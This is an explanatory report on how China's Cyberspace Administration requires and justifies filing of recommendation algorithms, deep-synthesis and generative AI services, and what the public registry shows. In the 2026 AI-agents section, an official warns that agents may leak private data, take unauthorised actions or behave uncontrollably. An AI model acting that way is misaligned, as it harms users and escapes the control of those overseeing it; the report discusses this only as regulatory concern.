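# How China's Cyberspace Administration explains and defends the filing of algorithms and generative AI services

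## The three rules that require filing

Companies that use algorithms to recommend, rank or generate content for the public in China often have to file information about those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. Filing (bei'an, 备案) means giving required information to an authority, which records it and acknowledges it with a number. Chinese law distinguishes filing from a licence (xuke, 许可), which is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful.

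Three sets of rules, which the CAC issued jointly with other government bodies, require filing. The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, those on deep synthesis on 10 January 2023, and the interim measures on generative AI services on 15 August 2023. Deep synthesis is the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Companies now face two procedures, an algorithm filing through an online system and a separate generative AI filing that includes technical tests.

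### The regulator

*Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), an analysis from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC to May 2011, when the State Council (the cabinet) set up a State Internet Information Office to manage and clean up online content. The office grew out of the Communist Party's propaganda system. In 2014 it merged with the staff office of a new party group on cybersecurity, chaired by Xi Jinping, and took its present English name. Since a reorganisation in 2018 it has formally been under the party's Central Committee, as a single institution with both a party name and a state name. Laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information have also extended its powers well beyond content.

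This double identity makes the CAC harder for outsiders to scrutinise. The agency publishes its rules and usually invites comment on drafts, but as of August 2022 it released no organisation chart, budget or annual disclosure report. It had also not issued the procedural rules on licensing that most Chinese regulators have.

### Filing and licensing

Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law, *中华人民共和国行政许可法* (2019), defines a licence as an authority's decision, after review, to let an applicant carry on a specific activity. Filing has no national statute of its own. The Guangzhou city government's rules on administrative filing, *广州市行政备案管理办法* (2010), define it as an authority requiring people or organisations to hand in materials about a specific activity and keeping them for reference. Article 7 of those rules forbids officials from running a licensing process under the name of filing.

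*行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a journal article by the legal scholar Wang Youhai (2023) on the types of administrative filing, distinguishes licences from filings by the duties involved. A licence lifts a general prohibition for applicants who qualify, while a filing imposes only a duty to report, so that the authority knows whom to supervise later. The depth of review usually differs too, since for most filings officials check only that the papers are complete and in proper form, not whether the contents are true.

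In practice, the distinction between filing and licensing is not always clear. Hefei's market regulator, for example, told lift-maintenance firms that they could not work in the city without filing. Wang Youhai uses the term "licence-type filing" for cases where officials examine the substance in advance and a firm that fails cannot operate. Wang considers this in effect a licence and argues that the authorities should either abolish it or lawfully convert it into one.

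Scholars also disagree about what kind of legal instrument can create a duty to file. Wang Youhai argues that it takes a law or regulation, because the duty is binding on those who must file. Other scholars think a ministry-level rule is enough where filing does not affect substantive rights. All three sets of rules on algorithms and AI are ministry-level rules, which rank below laws and regulations. By one count in the article, ministry-level rules are the basis for about three-fifths of the filing requirements that central government bodies administer.

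### Recommendation algorithms

The CAC issued the recommendation-algorithm provisions on 31 December 2021 with the national market regulator and the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology. Article 2, as translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), covers five kinds of algorithm: generative or synthetic, personalised recommendation, ranking and selection, search and filtering, and dispatching and decision-making. The provisions therefore apply to systems that assign orders to delivery riders as well as to short-video feeds. Every such service in mainland China has general duties, such as letting users switch off personalised recommendation.

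Article 24 requires filing only from providers of services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", and the same phrase triggers the duty in all the filing clauses. These providers have ten working days from the start of the service to submit their name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the content they intend to make public. They must report later changes to that information within ten working days, and if they close the service, they have twenty working days to cancel the filing.

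Article 25 gives the national or provincial cyberspace office 30 working days from receiving the materials to decide on a filing. If the materials are complete, the office must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise, it must refuse and give its reasons. Article 26 then requires the provider to display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. Article 27 separately requires the same providers to carry out a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations".

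Under this wording, algorithm filing is a report that providers make after launch, and completeness is the only test stated in Article 25. Article 33 allows the authorities to cancel a filing that a provider obtained with false materials, so acceptance does not rule out later scrutiny. But nothing in Articles 24 to 27 forbids a service to operate until its provider has filed. By contrast, a draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, the general regulation on online services, uses licence wording. Article 8 of the draft, which the CAC (2026) published for comment in July, would require approval from the telecommunications authorities for any internet information service and would bar anyone from providing one without it.

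### The public-opinion trigger

The trigger for filing comes from rules on security assessments for online services, which the CAC issued in November 2018. Article 2, translated in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), covers forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, communication groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing, mini-apps and similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or has the capacity to "incite the public to engage in specific activities". A single function is enough, so a fitness app with a chat room could qualify. The definition has no minimum number of users, and none of the later rules on algorithms or AI replaces it.

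Practitioners read the test broadly. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide to algorithm filing from the law firm Guantao, advise that almost any company providing information services to the public may meet it. Lawyers who help companies file have some reason to advise caution, and their advice does not bind the CAC. But the 2018 list supports their reading, because most consumer apps have some feature that an official could call "information sharing".

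Unlike Article 24 of the recommendation-algorithm provisions, Article 7 of the 2018 rules also requires a provider to submit a security assessment report before launching a service that meets the trigger. The provider may carry out the assessment itself. Officials then review the report on paper and may inspect the company if they think it necessary. The recommendation-algorithm provisions do not name the "relevant State regulations" they refer to, but these are probably the 2018 rules, which use the same phrase to define who must be assessed.

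That duty may soon have a firmer legal basis. According to CCTV News's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), the July 2026 draft would write the security assessment for services that meet the trigger into a State Council regulation.

### Deep synthesis

The CAC issued the deep-synthesis provisions on 25 November 2022 with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. The official text, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), covers face swapping, voice conversion and digital characters. It also covers text generation and question-and-answer dialogue, so chatbots came under filing rules before China had rules specifically on generative AI.

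Under Article 19, providers whose services meet the trigger must file, update and cancel their filings under the procedure in the recommendation-algorithm provisions. Article 19 also adds a new group of filers, the "technical supporters", which are organisations or individuals that supply the technology behind someone else's deep-synthesis service. They must file "by reference to" the clause on providers, but the sentence about them does not repeat the trigger. It is therefore somewhat unclear whether a supplier must file if its customers run only services with no public-opinion function. Article 20 separately requires providers to conduct a security assessment when they launch a new product, application or function that meets the trigger.

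Article 13 gives filing more practical force by requiring app stores to check whether deep-synthesis apps have completed their security assessment and filing, and to act against apps that break state rules, for instance by refusing to list them. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru report that the stores of Huawei, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi accept deep-synthesis and generative AI apps only after algorithm filing. Developers that depend on those stores therefore have to file before they can list such apps, whatever filing's legal category.

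### Generative AI

The CAC issued the interim measures on generative AI on 10 July 2023 with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning body), the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. Under Article 2 of the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies are exempt if they develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Article 22 includes anyone who offers the service through a programming interface in its definition of a provider, so a company can have duties even if it runs no app.

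Article 17, the one-sentence filing clause, requires a provider whose generative AI service meets the trigger to carry out a security assessment under the relevant state regulations. The provider must also file its algorithm, and any later changes or cancellation, under the recommendation-algorithm provisions. In its April 2023 draft, the CAC proposed that providers apply to it for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public, according to *China*, a legal summary from the Library of Congress. The final text limits the duty to services that meet the trigger, and it does not mention applying to the CAC for the assessment.

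Article 17 names only algorithm filing, not a separate filing for generative AI services. Yet *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, summarises the duty as a security assessment plus "generative AI service filing or registration". Registration (dengji, 登记) is a lighter local procedure for applications that call a model someone else has already filed. The separate filing most plausibly rests on the security assessment requirement. Separately from filing, a provider must obtain any licence that a law or administrative regulation requires for its service, under Article 23.

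The three sets of rules overlap. Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru point out that "generative or synthetic" algorithms are one of the five kinds in the recommendation-algorithm provisions, and that both deep synthesis and generative AI belong to that kind. A single service can therefore fall under all three sets of rules, and all three use the algorithm filing procedure in Articles 24 to 26 of the recommendation-algorithm provisions.

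### Three services compared

Suppose a company runs a public chatbot, an internal writing tool and a shopping site.

The chatbot generates text for the public in mainland China, so the generative AI measures apply. The deep-synthesis provisions also apply, because they list question-and-answer dialogue as a form of deep synthesis. If the filing trigger is read broadly, the company must file its algorithm under both Article 17 of the generative AI measures and Article 19 of the deep-synthesis provisions. It must then also carry out a security assessment. In practice, the company also needs a generative AI filing, or a registration if the chatbot calls another company's filed model.

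The internal tool may run on the same model. If only the company's staff use it, for example to draft memos, the exemption in Article 2 of the generative AI measures applies. The tool also doesn't give the public a place to express opinions, so the company has nothing to file. That could change if the company opened the tool to customers. The measures do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a tool that a company shares with a few business partners.

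The shopping site's recommender creates no content, so neither the deep-synthesis provisions nor the generative AI measures apply. It does fall under the recommendation-algorithm provisions, which, according to Xie and colleagues, cover e-commerce recommendation. Whether the company must file depends on the trigger. If the site only sorts a catalogue by a shopper's past purchases, the company can fairly argue that it doesn't meet the trigger. Live-streamed sales or a mini-app would weaken that argument considerably, because both are on the 2018 list, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise filing anyway. Article 21's ban on using algorithms to charge consumers unreasonably different prices applies whether or not the company files.

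### The rules in 2026

All three sets of rules were still in use in 2026, and on 13 May the CAC published filing information for 72 more services under the generative AI measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The July draft of the Internet Information Services Measures, open for comment until 2 August, would add a section on AI services and, according to MLex's *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026), expand the regulation from 27 articles to 94. A general AI law was still in preparation. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that the State Council's plan for the year called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation. In July the National Development and Reform Commission was still urging speed,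 according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly AI bulletin.

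## The reasons the CAC gives for filing

When the CAC issues a new rule, it usually publishes a set of questions and answers in which an unnamed "responsible official" explains the rule to reporters. It also carries commentaries on its rules, and its named officials explain them in speeches and interviews.

The fullest reasons for filing come from a commentary, which commits the CAC to very little because an agency can publish an argument without adopting it. The question-and-answer texts are the best evidence of the agency's position, because the official speaks for the agency. However, they have no legal force and contain less reasoning than the commentaries, and many of the answers only paraphrase the articles. A named official in a state media interview is easier to hold to a statement, but these interviews rarely explain how a rule is supposed to work.

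### What the officials' answers cover

The CAC's questions and answers on the recommendation-algorithm provisions, which the Qilu Evening News reprinted on 5 January 2022, give two grounds for the provisions as a whole. One is that party policy and existing law called for them. The CAC official cites the party's 2020–2025 plan for a society under the rule of law, which calls for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, along with the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The official also cites the September 2021 guiding opinions on algorithm governance. According to the official, the laws and the opinions provide the "top-level design", the general plan that more specific rules carry out. The official cites the opinions as authority but does not repeat any argument for filing from them.

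The official's other reason is the harm done by practices such as discrimination by algorithm, the use of customer data to charge regular buyers more, and designs that encourage addiction. The official argues that these practices disturb communication, markets and society, and threaten "ideological security", fairness and users' rights. The provisions should therefore, in the official's view, strengthen the capacity to "prevent and defuse" security risks and help the industry develop in an orderly way.

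When asked about filing, the official gives no reason for it. The answer restates who must file and by when, and mentions the filing number, later changes and cancellation. It lists the information to be filed as the provider's name, the form of service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, "etc.", without naming the self-assessment report, the item in Article 24 most directly concerned with risk. The next answer, on security assessments, gives no reason either. Neither answer presents filing as a way of controlling risk, although either would have been a natural place to do so.

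The CAC issued the deep-synthesis provisions later in 2022. Article 1 gives the purposes of the provisions as a whole, which are to strengthen the management of deep synthesis, promote core socialist values, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. It does not connect any of these purposes with filing in particular.

By 2023 the emphasis had moved towards development. In the CAC's questions and answers on the generative AI measures, reposted by police in the city of Fushun, the official begins with Xi Jinping's instructions to the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to value general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risk. The official then lists problems that generative AI has brought: false information, violations of personal information rights, weak data security and bias. The proposed remedy is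 "inclusive and prudent" supervision by category and level, which means that regulators leave new services room to grow and write different rules for different kinds of service. The longest of the nine answers is about promoting the industry through new applications, cooperation between companies and research institutes, domestically developed chips and frameworks, and shared computing power and training data.

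None of the nine answers mentions filing, the security assessment or Article 17. One question asks what the main governance systems in the measures are, and the official replies with the rules on training data and data labelling. The Fushun copy looks complete, because it starts with the background to the measures and ends with complaints, which the measures cover in Articles 15 and 18, on either side of the filing clause. But it is a repost on a local police website, and whoever copied it may have dropped a question.

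If nothing is missing, the CAC chose not to present filing to reporters as a main feature of the measures, though it may still have thought filing important. It had just narrowed its April draft and may have wanted reporters to cover the encouragement in the final text more than the obligations, but this is only a guess. Within weeks of the measures taking effect, the Han Kun lawyers Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023) wrote in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that algorithm filing and the security assessment were the core regulatory requirements for generative AI products. They also describe an app-store operator that announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT, saying the apps lacked the permits they needed in China.

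The official does describe some controls that apply before a service reaches the public. Providers must use lawful sources of training data, improve the quality of that data and take steps against discrimination when they design and train a model. Once a service is running, they must stop and remove any illegal output they find and retrain the model if necessary. All of these duties fall on the company, and none involves a regulator examining the model in advance.

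### The commentary of March 2022

The CAC's commentary *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* (2022) appeared on 3 March, two days after the recommendation-algorithm provisions took effect, and goes further than the official answers. The translation from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, carries no author's name, but the text reads like the work of a legal scholar. The commentator sorts the provisions under four principles, praises them as the first of their kind in the world and then advises that filing "still" needs further refinement, which an agency would not usually say about its own new rule.

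The commentator calls filing a form of "flexible governance" (柔性治理) whose functions include collecting information, making information public and encouraging companies to govern themselves. The commentator does not explain how filing would do this, but Article 24 suggests how it might. Providers must file their name and the type of algorithm, so the regulator knows which companies run which types. Users and researchers can check the content that companies submit for publication. A company that has to write a self-assessment report also has to examine its own safeguards. None of these functions requires an official to test or approve an algorithm.

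A guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes algorithm filing as mandatory, so "flexible" makes more sense as a description of method than as a claim that filing is voluntary. The state obtains information and publishes some of it, but does not grant or refuse permission, which is close to the ordinary legal meaning of filing. This reading also limits how far the commentary can support the CAC's later practice. The commentator was writing more than a year before the generative AI measures, about a procedure with no technical tests, so the three functions cannot by themselves justify testing a chatbot before its release.

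Scholars still give much the same reasons for filing. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article in a social-science journal of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, says filing collects and discloses information and promotes self-governance and compliance in companies. It also finds that authorities do not fully perform their filing duties, that the rules need work and that supporting systems are missing. It proposes, among other things, clearer standards for review and a way for government departments to share what companies have filed. If officials do not share the information, collecting it is less useful than the commentary suggests.

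The commentator also explains why only some companies have to file, presenting this as an example of governance by level and category, which spares most services a "one-size-fits-all" law. Services that meet the public-opinion trigger must also file and conduct self-assessments "because they involve national security risks". The commentator gives no further argument for the link between public opinion and national security.

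This is a reason for the state to watch such services more closely, but it does not show that filing is a good way to watch them. It also fits poorly with the harms the official listed in January 2022. A shopping app can overcharge regular customers, and a dispatch system can push delivery riders too hard, without giving anyone a channel for expressing opinions. The provisions address those cases through direct duties to workers and consumers, which do not depend on filing. This division is defensible, but it makes filing mainly a safeguard against political risk. The CAC would need another argument to claim that filing reduces discrimination or unfair prices.

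Local officials do not always keep to the narrow trigger for filing. According to the Guangzhou guide, every company that uses recommendation algorithms to provide information services in China must file. However, a margin comment in the same guide quotes Article 24, including the trigger.

### Control before harm occurs

Ex ante governance means control that applies before a service reaches the public, as opposed to correction or punishment afterwards. As a defence of filing, the argument would run roughly as follows:

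1. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people can damage national security and public order.
2. Such damage spreads fast and is hard to undo, so punishing the company afterwards comes too late.
3. Filing makes the company examine its algorithm, and tells the regulator about it, before the damage happens.
4. The company or the regulator then corrects the weaknesses it finds.

Filing therefore reduces the risk of harm in advance.

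The March 2022 commentary makes the point about national security and outlines the one about information and self-examination. It does not argue that the damage would be hard to undo, or describe what officials do with the information they receive. The argument depends heavily on what officials do, because a report the regulator does not act on prevents no harm, except perhaps through the company's own efforts. Companies may also file an algorithm after launch, so the regulator may learn of it only when the public is already using it. The argument suits the security assessment and the generative AI filing, which involves testing, better.

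The officials do not go as far as this argument. The closest wording in the 2022 answers is the phrase about preventing and defusing risks, which the official applies to the provisions as a whole. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, discussed generative AI filing in an interview on 12 August 2024, which Xinhua reported in *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024). He said that more than 190 models had been filed ("registered", in Xinhua's English) and opened to the public, with over 600 million registered users, and presented this as a sign of favourable and orderly development. A high number of filings can show that an industry is growing under supervision, but it is not evidence that filing stopped anything harmful, and Zhuang did not present it as such.

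Commentators are more direct. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, Liu Tianlong (2025), a master's student in law, describes algorithm filing as "agile governance" that should balance safety with innovation, and lists control of algorithmic risk among its benefits. But Liu thinks these benefits have yet to be secured, because lawyers dispute what kind of administrative act filing is, the rules leave the required content unclear, and disclosure is weak. Liu wants the authorities to fix these problems so that filing can work as intended.

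In *热点回应丨智能体进入“联网时代”？* (2026), an article in Science and Technology Daily, Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, proposes verifying AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with some autonomy) beforehand, auditing their behaviour while they run and tracing what happened afterwards. Wu argues that agents are harder to govern than apps with fixed functions because they learn, change and call on other agents. Verification is much more demanding than filing, and if a system keeps changing, there is also less reason to rely on any single check before launch.

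On this evidence, the claim that filing controls risk before harm occurs is inferred from the rules and the commentaries, and CAC officials have not spelled it out. The agency gives more modest reasons in its routine notices. In *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, the CAC presents the work as promoting the innovative development and standardised use of generative AI. On 9 November 2026 it replaced the 2022 algorithm filing system with a single system for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services. The CAC said it made the change to make filing more standardised, and to make it easier for companies to submit information and for the public to look it up. Both reasons concern administration and access to information, and they fit the commentary's account of filing better than the claim that it controls risk in advance.

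### AI agents in 2026

The harms officials cite have changed from discrimination and addiction in 2022, to false information and bias in 2023, and now to the actions of AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the state planning body and the industry ministry issued opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the opinions as a way to foster agents' orderly growth. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official warns that agents have high autonomy and extensive permissions, and that they may leak private data, take unauthorised actions or behave in ways nobody controls.

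The official does not mention filing when explaining the background to the opinions and the thinking behind them. The official cites Xi Jinping's call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wants agents to be safe and controllable throughout their development, deployment and promotion. This is closer to ex ante governance than anything the officials said about filing in 2022, but the means are different. The text of the opinions, in a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, calls for technical standards, including mandatory ones in fields such as healthcare and transport. It also calls for tools that can detect an agent's improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. The opinions say the governance system should fit smoothly with existing policies and regulations, and they give no sign of replacing the filing rules. However, their opening principles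 do not make filing the basis for controlling agents.

In practice, filing might matter less for agents. An article that the CAC reposted from Xinhua in November 2026 describes agents that decide when each box in a ZTE warehouse should move, and a Nubia phone whose assistant orders a car after a single spoken request. A mistake by either could be costly without having anything to do with public opinion. The warehouse agents also work inside the company, so ZTE probably would not have to file them. The article's list of recent improvements in the rules for agents includes the May opinions and seven national standards on connecting agents to one another, but not filing.

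The CAC nevertheless continues to use filing for new kinds of product. The services that completed generative AI filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one that offers human-like interaction. Separate rules on human-like AI services, introduced partly because of concern that users were becoming emotionally dependent on such services, took effect on 15 July. According to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a CAC official said those rules aim for sound development and regulated application, almost the same words as in the filing notices. An agent that generates content for the public may therefore still have to file under the 2023 measures if it meets the public-opinion trigger, even though the official's main worry about agents is that they might act without permission.

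## What companies file about their algorithms and what the public sees

The CAC announced its online algorithm filing system in a notice on 28 February 2022 and opened it on 1 March, the day the recommendation-algorithm provisions took effect. According to China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022), companies could submit their information and check the status of a filing on the website, and ordinary users could look up the entries. The system recorded only the recommendation service and the technology behind it. The CAC replaced it with the combined system in November 2026.

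### What a company submits

A company first files information about itself, then about each product that uses an algorithm. The information covers the company's business, the staff responsible, what the algorithm does, security controls, monitoring and emergency procedures, according to *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign developers enter the Chinese market.

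The Guangzhou guide lists four main documents: a commitment letter, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment report and the text the company proposes to make public. Liu Tianlong adds that companies must set up a body in charge of algorithm security, with management rules and an incident response plan.

In the self-assessment report, the company describes its algorithm's security risks and its safeguards. The claim that filing controls risk depends most on this report, but the public cannot read it.

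### Review and penalties

Liu describes the cyberspace office's review as formal rather than substantive, which agrees with the completeness test in Article 25. The provisions allow 30 working days for review. AppInChina says the whole process can take up to 40, and warns that foreign-invested companies may struggle to get approval. If officials checked only for missing papers, ownership should make little difference, so the warning suggests that some of them look further. But AppInChina sells market-entry services, so it has some reason to make the process sound difficult.

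Once the office accepts the filing, the company must display its number, report later changes and cancel the filing if the service closes.

The fines are small for a large company. Under Article 31 of the recommendation-algorithm provisions, where no other law covers the case, a provider that fails to file or to display its filing number faces a warning, public criticism and an order to correct the problem by a deadline. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to stop updating its content and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly US$1,400 to US$14,000). Under Article 33, they cancel filings made with false materials and, in serious cases, can impose the same fine. For a news or video app, a ban on new content would cost far more than the fine.

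Some published enforcement cases concern duties other than filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* summarises ten typical enforcement cases that the CAC publicised in September 2025. One, against a technology company in Zhejiang, involved the safety assessment for deep synthesis.

### Filing after launch

Under Article 24, a company can release an algorithm to the public before filing it. The company has ten working days after the release to file, and the cyberspace office then has 30 working days to decide. A short-video app can therefore run for about eight weeks before the office has to reach a decision about its algorithm. A company can also change an algorithm before reporting the change, because the ten days for reporting begin once it has made the change.

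This is hard to reconcile with the claim that filing controls risk before harm occurs. A defender of the claim could reply that companies have to start preparing before launch, because the self-assessment report is due with the rest of the materials and a company can hardly examine its data, algorithm and safeguards properly in two weeks. By starting early, it might fix weaknesses that it would otherwise have missed.

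The reply has some force, but it defends control by the company, with the regulator learning of the results later. It also assumes that companies take the report seriously. Article 24 doesn't require them to finish it before launch, and a company that treats it as paperwork can write it in the second week after launch. The reply works better for deep-synthesis apps, because the large Android app stores want to see a filing before they list an app. The stores' policy, more than the deadline in Article 24, puts filing ahead of release, but a service that runs only on a website can avoid the stores.

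### The inspection campaign of 2022

On 8 April 2022, the CAC's secretariat ordered a campaign on algorithms that was to run until early December, set out in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). Companies were to review their own algorithms against the new provisions and correct any problems. Joint teams led by the CAC would visit some companies, and local offices could inspect others. Officials would also explain the filing rules to companies and press them to file promptly.

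The notice treats filing and inspection as separate tasks. Inspectors were to check whether a company complied with the provisions and how well it could keep its algorithms secure, focusing on large platforms that could sway public opinion. They were to set a deadline for correcting any weak safeguards they found. Inspection comes much closer to controlling risk than accepting a complete set of papers does, but it mostly concerned services already in public use. Filing could have helped officials decide which companies to visit, although the notice does not describe it that way.

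Beyond technical safety, the CAC also wanted platforms to use algorithms to spread more "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting content, and to deal with illegal and harmful information.

### The published lists

The CAC published its first list during the campaign, in August 2022. *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022) lists 30 algorithms from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Meituan and Tencent. Seventeen are personalised recommenders, four search and filter, four rank content, three dispatch or schedule deliveries, and two generate or synthesise content. More lists followed, including one in April 2023.

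The Cyberspace Administration publishes a separate series of lists for deep-synthesis algorithms. The first, in June 2023, had 41 entries, including large models, image and video generators, synthetic voices and customer-service bots. Well-known companies made up about half the entries, according to TechNode's *China’s cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023). Liu counts 940 algorithms after five batches, as of April 2024. The next two batches added 492 and 487, bringing the total to 1,919 by August 2024.

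The South China Morning Post's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* shows how wide the legal category is. The August 2024 batch included a portrait generator from Baidu, but also a search algorithm in Tencent's WeChat and a tool that helps people write documents in Alibaba's office app DingTalk. The headline's "approves" is stronger than the wording of the rules.

The lists also include suppliers of the underlying technology, and Xie and colleagues read the public-opinion trigger as covering both suppliers and service providers. Generative AI products also add to the numbers, under a requirement that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

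The CAC published its nineteenth deep-synthesis batch on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. The timeline doesn't include entry counts, which makes the current total harder to determine. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on more than 6,000 deep-synthesis and generative AI records from the registry up to November 2025. Almost a year later, the CAC had counted 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications. Even if the study had already included all 2,200, about 3,800 of its records would be for deep synthesis. The true number was probably higher, and the CAC has published more batches since the study.

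### One entry, field by field

Weibo, a microblogging platform, has a "hot search" list of trending topics that many people in China use to follow the news. Its algorithm is number seven on the August 2022 list.

| Field | Weibo's entry |
|---|---|
| Algorithm name | Weibo hot search algorithm |
| Category | Ranking and selection |
| Company | Beijing Weimeng Chuangke Network Technology |
| Product | Weibo (app, website and mini-app) |
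| Main use | Selects trending content for the hot-search list and ranks it by data on users' searches, discussion and sharing |
| Filing number | 网信算备110108077222703220015号 |
| Remarks | Blank |

The name, company and product fields identify who is responsible, which is useful when a company's legal name differs from its app's. The category is one of the five kinds of algorithm in the provisions. The list has no key to the filing numbers, but they follow a pattern. Weibo's begins with 110108, the official code for Beijing's Haidian district. The next eight digits are the same for both of Weibo's algorithms on the list and probably identify the company. The 3 that follows appears in every ranking algorithm's number, where personalised recommenders all have a 2. The 22 is evidently the year.

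Only the "main use" field describes how the algorithm works. A longer public page in the filing system went slightly further. As Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China’s Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, report, Weibo described a calculation that amounts to:

popularity = (searches + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate

Sheehan and Du, then both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute, remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could have guessed as much. The description does not explain how Weibo measures each quantity, over what period, or whether staff can add and remove topics, so a user cannot learn from it why a topic suddenly disappeared from the list.

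Other entries are a little more revealing. According to Tencent's entry, its news ranking uses "intervention strategies", so readers at least know that popularity is not the only factor. Meituan's dispatch algorithm, according to its entry, estimates delivery times and matches orders with riders. But riders cannot tell from the list whether the estimate allows for rain or heavy traffic, even though pressure on delivery riders was one of the problems the provisions were meant to address.

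Companies also publish their own explanations, because Article 16 separately requires them to tell users about an algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main mechanism. In *爱奇艺算法备案情况公示*, the video platform iQIYI gives several paragraphs on each of four algorithms. It says its recommender predicts which videos a user will click on, then adjusts the results through content controls, filters, a check for variety and manual rules. This is better than Weibo's formula, but iQIYI does not disclose the manual rules or give an error rate for the algorithm that screens uploads for illegal content.

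### What the regulator sees

The CAC receives more information about algorithms than it publishes. Sheehan and Du examined the filing system's user manual in 2022 and found screenshots of forms that do not appear in the public entries. On one form, the company is asked to list every open-source and self-built dataset it used to train the model, and the source of each, and to state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another page, the company uploads its self-assessment report as a PDF. The manual also mentions sections on the algorithm's strategy and on risk prevention, but has no pictures of them.

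Sheehan and Du found no sign that filing gave the government direct access to companies' algorithms or code, as some observers had assumed. They also could not tell how demanding the self-assessment was, and thought it could be anything from cursory to comprehensive. The manual does not define security, so a company might write mainly about illegal content, or about attacks on its model.

They also doubted the expertise of CAC officials, citing a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their technology to them. Even a full list of datasets reduces risk only if someone at the agency can recognise a bad dataset. This evidence dates from the system's first year, and officials have since handled thousands of filings, so it is a weak guide to their competence today.

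Sheehan and Du nevertheless thought the registry could become important. Before it existed, officials did not know what information they lacked. A basic record of the country's most influential algorithms could show them what was missing and give them a basis for demanding more information. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet, which outsiders often called futile until the government learned enough to tighten its controls.

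Later events support this prediction. The CAC extended the filing procedure to deep synthesis and then to generative AI, where it now asks companies for much more. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) described the registry as having grown into a "cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance. If so, the registry may have contributed to safety mainly through the stricter rules that followed.

Researchers have used the registry mostly to study the industry. ChinaTalk's study, which leaves out recommendation algorithms, argues that Chinese AI development is much less centrally directed than talk of an "AI race" implies. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* finds that state-affiliated bodies registered about 22% of generative AI tools and foreign companies 0.5%. Both studies show that the public lists are a useful record of who offers what, but the lists cannot show whether filing made any of these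 products safer because they contain only names and uses.

### Liu Tianlong's criticisms

Liu describes several competing views of the legal nature of algorithm filing. Some lawyers see it as effectively a licence because, in their view, an unfiled product may not enter the market. Others see it as official confirmation, which lets users rely on the company's status. A third group treats it as notification, which means officials must accept complete papers and the company remains responsible for any harm. Liu prefers to call it a "factual act" (事实行为), meaning that officials collect and publish information without directly changing anyone's rights or duties.

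If filing were confirmation, a company might cite its filing number as evidence that the state had found its algorithm acceptable. In Liu's view, the number would show only that the company had filed.

Liu also finds the required content too vague and too uniform. The forms require much the same information about every algorithm, whatever its risk, and include no warning to companies about possible conflicts with trade secrets or sensitive personal data. The five categories are hard to apply consistently. The CAC's list puts Baidu's tool for detecting illegal posts under search and filtering, but iQIYI's similar tool is filed under dispatching and decision-making, if the numbering pattern holds.

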